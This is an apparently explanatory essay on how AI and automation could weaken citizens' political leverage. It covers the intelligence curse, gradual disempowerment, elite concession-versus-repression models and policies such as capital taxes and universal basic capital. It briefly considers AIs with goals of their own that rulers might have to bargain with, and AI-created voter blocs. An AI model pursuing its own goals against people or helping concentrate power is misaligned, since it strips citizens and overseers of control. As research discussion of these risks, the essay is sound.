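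Governments currently need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and interpret the law. AI could reduce all three needs. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, and they usually have relatives among the people they are supposed to control, while machines have no such ties. If AI drafted laws, they could become so complicated that people would need AI to understand their own rights.

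If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would no longer go hungry. But they would depend more on a government that no longer needed their taxes and could threaten to stop their payments. People could lose power this way without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that does not, and a country that limits automation may fall behind its rivals.

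Drago and Laine base their argument about the intelligence curse on similar incentives. They argue that states and companies treat people well because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their leaders' hold on power. Technology firms, for example, have offered engineers free meals and laundry because the firms needed their skills. Drago and Laine also argue that the government would have less reason to pay for schools if educating children no longer increased its revenue. This is their reply to people who expect teaching to survive automation because parents will always prefer a human teacher.

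Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to get similar shares from AI companies, Drago and Laine would regard it as a sign of the curse they describe. But Norwegians have kept their political rights, so a government's source of revenue can't by itself show whether rights will erode.

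### The supports of democracy that AI could weaken

Von Knebel identifies six advantages that helped democracy to spread or survive and considers how automation would affect each. The last column of the table gives reasons to doubt that the advantage would disappear.

| What has supported democracy | How AI could weaken it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that reduced inequality | Owners of computing power and data could take most of the gains | Richer democracies are less likely to start sliding towards autocracy |
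| Rulers' need for soldiers and fear of revolt | Drones could replace soldiers, and surveillance could stop revolts early | Autonomous weapons could also reach ordinary people |
| Employers' need for educated workers | AI could do skilled work | AI companies still compete for talented staff |
| Faster economic growth and innovation | AI could innovate just as well for a dictatorship | Studies disagree about whether democracy increases innovation |
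| Success in war | Motivated soldiers would matter less, and autocrats might use new weapons with fewer scruples | Democracies have also won by choosing their wars carefully |
| Better use of information | A central government could process far more data | It would still have to find out what people want |

Goldstein and Salib argue that a central planner with unlimited computing power could still lack information about what people want, because people often cannot say what they want until they have to choose between real goods at real prices. The Soviet Union's planners also could not process enough information, and AI might solve that problem.

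Von Knebel does not measure how much each advantage contributed. If democracy needed only one or two of them, it might survive the loss of the rest, but automation threatens all six at once. Growth would also help democracies already in trouble the least. In research von Knebel cites, economic development made a slide towards autocracy less likely to begin but did not help stop one. In 2023, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic.

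### Idle citizens and scarce land

Duvenaud thinks a government might come to see unemployed citizens as a threat. If people lived entirely on state payments, they could become richer only by persuading the government to give their own group more, and many might become full-time activists. Today people can earn more without taking anything from their neighbours. If total payments were fixed, every gain for one group would be a loss for another, so people would have less reason to defend each other's freedom to campaign.

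He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that states can tolerate civil disobedience because most people have jobs and cannot block roads all day. He thought that if 30 or 40 percent of people had unlimited free time, a state that let them all protest as effectively as they can now would collapse. Governments would also have less reason to let people move around freely, since people would no longer need to get to work.

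Wiblin pointed out a tension in this argument, because people would lose political power just as they became better able to cause trouble. Duvenaud replied that this ability would itself provoke the crackdown. The argument therefore requires protest to be dangerous enough to frighten a government but too weak to defeat it. It also assumes that idle people would want to spend their time on politics. Pensioners already have free time and a state income, and in most countries they defend their payments mainly by voting.

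Duvenaud expects most people to live very well at first, as goods and services become cheap. But if the machine economy kept doubling in size, it could eventually run short of land or energy and compete with people for them. An acre that supports one family might instead power computers running millions of AIs, and many might then consider the family's way of life selfish. Highland tenants lost their valleys in a similar way, when sheep farmers could pay more for the land.

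Wiblin suggested that by then people could have reserved part of the Earth for themselves, while AIs used the far greater resources of space. Duvenaud thought this plausible only if a global authority could make and keep such a promise. Without one, whoever lived next to the reserved land would always have a reason to take a little more of it. He admitted he had no decisive argument that people would lose even a small share. This danger is also the most distant he described, because the machine economy would first have to become enormous.

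### When elites would rather concede

Goldstein and Salib summarise a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that explains why elites share power. In the model, the rich at first decide how much tax to pay, and the poor can only accept this or revolt. Even a failed revolt destroys wealth, so when the threat is serious, the rich would rather pay the poor than fight them.

But the threat comes and goes, and the poor expect the rich to stop paying once it has passed. They may therefore reject the offer and revolt while they can. If the rich give them the vote, the promise becomes believable, because the typical voter then sets taxes and the rich cannot easily take the vote back.

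With invented numbers, the elite's basic choice looks like this:

| | Cost of conceding | Cost of repression | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 30 | 40 | Concede |
| Automation makes repression cheap | 30 | 10 | Repress |
| Growth also makes a decent living cheap to provide | 2 | 10 | Concede |

In the last row, the elite can give everyone food, housing and health care for 2, but if it also allowed elections, voters might still take 30 or more. Its cheapest course is to provide a decent living and keep power, much as the Gulf monarchies have done. Growth could therefore protect claims on resources better than political rights, although a simple leverage theory predicts that claims on resources would go first. This support would not be secure either, because the elite would save money by ending it if the cost of repression later fell to 1.

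Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that fits the model. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies, and each received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people living under an autocrat with advanced AI, because the autocrat could detect nearly every serious threat.

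Citizens of democracies already have the vote, so anyone who wanted to repress them would first have to overthrow the government. If the elite would lose 25 by staging a coup and another 10 by repressing citizens afterwards, the total of 35 would be more than the 30 they lose under democracy, and elections would continue.

Automation could make coups easier too. Duvenaud points out that plotters now have to win over many soldiers. If somebody announces on the radio that they are the new president, people can call soldiers they know to check. If the army were made up of robots, the few people with administrator access might hold power.

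Repression may not become easy, however. Goldstein and Salib note that new technology could also give ordinary people access to very destructive weapons, which would give leaders more to fear. Rulers might also have to bargain with AIs that had goals of their own. Both possibilities are worrying, but they make it uncertain whether automation would favour the state.

### Could voters keep control?

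Goldstein and Salib think that writers on gradual disempowerment underestimate democracy. If AI took most people's jobs, a majority would want redistribution to keep from starving, and politicians would have to provide it to win elections. People who received a large share of AI's income would remain the economy's main customers, so companies would still make what those people wanted, even if AIs did all the work.

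They also reject the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi describes a rentier state as one that lives mainly on money from abroad, which only a few of its people help to earn. In a democracy with private AI companies, the government would instead need the companies' owners to pay their taxes, and those owners could threaten to stop production, just as workers can strike today.

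How well the government's need for cooperation protects people's rights depends on who owns the AI. If millions of people held shares, the government would need the cooperation of millions, but if one company owned everything, most citizens would have nothing to withhold. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters could still win, because a company with few owners is an easy target for taxes. Suppose the company earned 80 percent of the country's income and its owners were 1 percent of voters. A party that promised to tax away half of the company's income could offer the other 99 percent of voters 40 percent of the country's income and lose hardly any votes.

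Majorities do not always use this power. American voters let the top income tax rate fall steeply in the decades after the Second World War. A company that rich could also spend heavily on lobbying, as the tobacco industry did for decades. And a vote to tax it would achieve nothing unless the police and the army, however automated, obeyed the elected government.

Goldstein and Salib warn that if AIs could vote, anyone who could pay for enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters and effectively buy an election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that only serve an owner, or limiting AIs' total share of the vote.

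Goldstein and Salib's main historical evidence is the Industrial Revolution. Karl Marx expected capitalism to keep wages low and concentrate power, but wages rose, governments built welfare states and far more people gained political power. Nobody could have predicted the details, and Goldstein and Salib expect markets and elections to produce unforeseen solutions again. The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that democracies can adapt to a huge economic change, but it is weaker evidence about full automation because industrial employers still needed workers.

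### Law, trade and resistance

Barnett's argument that general laws protect weak people could also apply to an AI economy, because AI companies would have reasons to want such laws. A company that rents computers, borrows money and licenses software needs courts that enforce contracts. If it seized a pensioner's shares, its investors would wonder whether their own property was safe. Buying land from people may also be cheaper than fighting them for it.

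These reasons protect what people own better than what the government gives them. Lenders would worry about a government that confiscated shares, but might welcome one that cut welfare. Governments can also keep a law in place and change who benefits from it, as Kuwait did by withdrawing citizenship.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out how people would react. In these scenarios, each loss of influence leads to the next with very little resistance, but people organise against technologies that they believe threaten them. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may protest even if bad management was the real cause. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites, the English textile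 workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812.

Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social security, while China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. The United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. The worldwide and permanent loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would require all these systems to fail, but the paper argues that economic and military competition would push cautious countries to copy the others.

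Resistance could also split a society. People whose jobs or investments depend on AI might defend it, while those it has displaced fight to stop it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the technology arrives.

This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but the resisters could still lose. The Swing rioters lost much of their right to poor relief within four years, while Highland crofters, who had votes and outside allies, won secure holdings.

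### How an AI economy would differ from the past

In most earlier cases, one group lost a right while the rest of society kept it. Automation could threaten nearly everyone's position at once. The people affected would then share an interest and, in a democracy, form a majority. But there would be fewer working taxpayers to support them, and no large group with secure jobs to speak up for them.

Workers might not see their common interest at first. If AI replaces office workers before robots can replace builders and nurses, the builders and nurses may have little sympathy for them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that manual workers could even gain until there were enough robots. Politicians could use that interval to reduce the rights of people who had already lost their jobs.

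Citizens of democracies would also start with the vote, which Eastern European serfs and the farm labourers of 1834 did not have. Black men in Louisiana had the vote and lost it, but white voters outnumbered them, and excluding a majority would be harder. A government might still exclude one small group after another. It could also let everyone keep the vote while officials and AI systems made the important decisions, so that elections continued but changed little.

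Supporting people may become much cheaper relative to output. If a decent living costs $20,000 a year and the economy produces $80,000 per person, supporting everyone takes a quarter of output. If output grows tenfold and the cost of living stays the same, it takes only 2.5 percent. Apart from a few oil states, no earlier society could have supported its people so easily without their work. But low cost does not guarantee support. Officials in Leflore County cut off food that cost them little, apparently to keep Black residents from voting. A shortage of land or energy could also make supporting people expensive again.

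Finally, governments may need far fewer people to enforce their decisions. Eastern European lords relied on one another to return runaways, Highland landlords called in soldiers, and the Nazi killing programme used doctors, clerks and bus drivers. Any of these people could have refused, but most did not. Automation would remove the possibility of refusal, which has often failed as a protection but would still be a serious loss, because a ruler who depends on people can never be certain that they will obey.

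### What people could secure while they are still needed

AI companies still depend on people as customers, engineers and workers in physical jobs that robots cannot do. They also need land and electricity for data centres, and often the consent of nearby residents. A town can demand lower energy bills or a share of the revenue in return. But the company may go elsewhere if the town asks for too much, and the town has less to bargain with once the data centre is running. National governments have a stronger position, because they can set the same terms everywhere in the country.

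If people's leverage will decline, they have a reason to use it early, as Norway did when it taxed oil companies heavily before oil made the country rich. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares several ways to share the income from AI. In its model, once AI can do every essential task, software becomes plentiful, physical capital such as computers and robots is the scarce input, and the owners of that capital receive almost all income.

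A token tax charges for the use of AI models, which process text in small units called tokens. It could raise useful amounts in the early years, but the income it taxes would shrink as a share of the economy. A tax on capital, including computers and robots, would last longer because it would apply to the part of the economy that kept growing.

The government could fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Suppose it sets the total at 20 when the economy produces 100. If the economy then grows to 1,000 and the total stays fixed, the payment's share of output falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. The government could promise to raise the payment in line with income from capital, but owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against those increases.

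Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a right to part of the income from capital, so payments would grow automatically. It would also change who owns the economy. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), is above 0.9 for ownership of public companies' shares and 0.42 for income before redistribution. People could not be allowed to sell their basic capital, since otherwise ownership would soon become concentrated again.

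Ownership may be harder to take away than a welfare payment, since other investors have an interest in protecting property. But if the government ran the fund, it might withhold income from its critics, so the fund's members would still need courts and elections that could stop the government from doing so.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes other ways to protect people's influence, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. It regards limits on AI as temporary, because the more they cost companies, the harder companies will try to avoid them. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them, and eventually to give everyone control of their own AI. This would preserve some leverage, but an employer who can save money by replacing workers has little reason to choose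 such technology.

Countries without large AI companies would be in a weaker position. Their citizens cannot vote in the countries where the companies are based, and Drago and Laine doubt that any government would pay a basic income to foreigners. A country that taxes capital heavily may also drive it abroad. One proposal for a basic capital fund would therefore base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so that companies could not avoid paying by moving their headquarters. A country could threaten to exclude companies that refused to pay, but the threat would work only while its people had enough money to be worth selling to. The country would have to set up the fund before their wages collapsed.
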